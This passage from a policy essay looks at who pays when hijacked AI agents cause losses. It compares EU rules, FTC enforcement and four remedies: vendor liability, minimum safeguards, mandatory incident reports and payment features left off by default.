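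They still wouldn't help Dana, because the directive covers injury, property damage and the destruction of personal data, but not purely financial losses or breaches of privacy. Dana might have a claim if a hijacked agent permanently deleted Dana's family photos, but would need to rely on other laws if it sent the photos or $2,000 to a stranger.

| Rule | Does it apply in December 2026? | Does it cover hosted agents? |
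|---|---|---|
| Reporting exploited flaws and severe incidents | Yes, since 11 September | Yes, if the servers support an app that the vendor supplies |
| Secure defaults and updates | No, it starts on 11 December 2027 | Same as above |
| New product liability rules | Yes, for products placed on the market after 9 December | Yes |

### The Federal Trade Commission

The United States has no general equivalent of the Cyber Resilience Act, but the FTC can act against most companies for unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. It is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

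Both tests could apply to security debt. If a vendor falsely claimed that its agent couldn't send money without approval, the FTC could call the claim deceptive. A vendor that warned users about prompt injection would be harder to accuse of deception, and it would probably argue that users could have avoided the harm by heeding the warning. The evidence on repeated prompts is a good answer to that argument. The vendor could also point to the time its agent saves people, which counts as a benefit.

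In mid-October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). The FTC uses such demands to find out whether a company has broken the law, and the inquiries could end without a case.

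An FTC case might not cost a vendor much at first. The agency generally can't fine a company for a first violation of the ban on unfair or deceptive practices, and a 2021 Supreme Court decision made it harder to win refunds for consumers. The FTC can obtain an order that governs the company's conduct for years, as it did with Zoom, and then seek penalties if the company violates the order. FTC enforcement should therefore deter a repeat offender more than a company deciding whether to launch its first agent.

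### Four possible remedies

We can roughly compare the remedies using the earlier example of a four-week delay. Waiting would have cost the vendor $40 million in lost growth and prevented $70 million of harm. But the vendor bore only 20% of the harm, or $14 million, so it shipped without waiting.

Making the vendor liable would raise its share of the losses. If the vendor bore 60%, waiting would save it $42 million, so it would delay the launch. One way to shift losses is to treat payments by hijacked agents as unauthorised. Dana would then lose at most $50, the bank would cover $1,950, and banks would have a strong reason to demand repayment from vendors or refuse to deal with careless ones. The CFPB could propose such a rule, but Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Releases Semiannual Regulatory Agenda* (2026) found no major new consumer protections in the agency's plans. Rust (2026), in *Statement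 for the Record*, calls the existing protection for scam victims "at best thin".

Liability does little to deter a company that can't pay. If a start-up with $5 million would owe $60 million after shipping early and $18 million after waiting, it would go bankrupt either way, so liability gives it no reason to wait. Lawmakers could require insurance, but the premiums might drive out small firms, and volunteers who write open-source agents couldn't afford them. The EU directive exempts open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, which protects those volunteers but leaves their users without a claim. Some customers would also falsely blame a hijacked agent for purchases they regretted, though reliable logs would help identify these false claims.

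**Minimum standards** would stop vendors from releasing an agent without certain protections. A rule might require a check outside the model before any payment to a new recipient. Such a rule can work even if the vendor bears none of the harm. It would apply to competitors too, so a careful vendor wouldn't lose users to a rival that skipped these protections.

The cost of proving compliance falls hardest on small companies. A $1 million assessment costs 10 cents per user for a vendor with 10 million users and $100 per user for one with 10,000. Rules that require today's methods could also discourage better ones. Requiring a result, such as blocking payments to unapproved recipients, would leave more room for new designs than requiring a particular kind of prompt. The Cyber Resilience Act exempts open-source projects that nobody runs commercially and sets lighter duties for organisations that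 support them, but a company selling an agent built on that code would still have the full duties.

**Mandatory incident reports** would probably affect repairs more than launch dates. If bad publicity raised the vendor's share of the harm from 20% to 30%, waiting would save it $21 million, well short of $40 million. But reports with discovery and repair dates would let outsiders calculate exposure, which they can't do for some of the flaws found in Muse. Buyers and insurers could then more easily favour vendors that fix problems quickly.

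A reporting duty can also punish the vendors that search hardest for incidents, because they will have more to report. Regulators would need to check how vendors search and avoid ranking vendors by the number of incidents they report. Publishing details too early could help attackers, so vendors could report confidentially first and publicly after the repair. A 24-hour deadline would still be much harder for a three-person company to meet than for Meta, so the EU Act exempts small firms from fines for missing that first deadline.

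**Limits on default activation** could reduce harm without delaying the launch. Suppose payments cause $50 million of the $100 million in expected harm, and only one user in five turns them on when they are off by default. If those users face average risks, the limit prevents $40 million of harm. The vendor would save only $8 million of that, so it wouldn't voluntarily make the change if doing so cost $12 million in growth. A rule would require the change of both the vendor and its rivals.

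The limit would inconvenience people who would benefit from the feature but never find the setting, including some who need an agent because they struggle with websites. It would also provide less protection than expected if vendors nagged users until they agreed, or if those who opted in had the most money at risk. Small firms might mind this rule least, because someone who seeks out a little-known agent will probably turn on the features they came for. A large platform that adds an agent to an existing app relies much more on users keeping the default settings.
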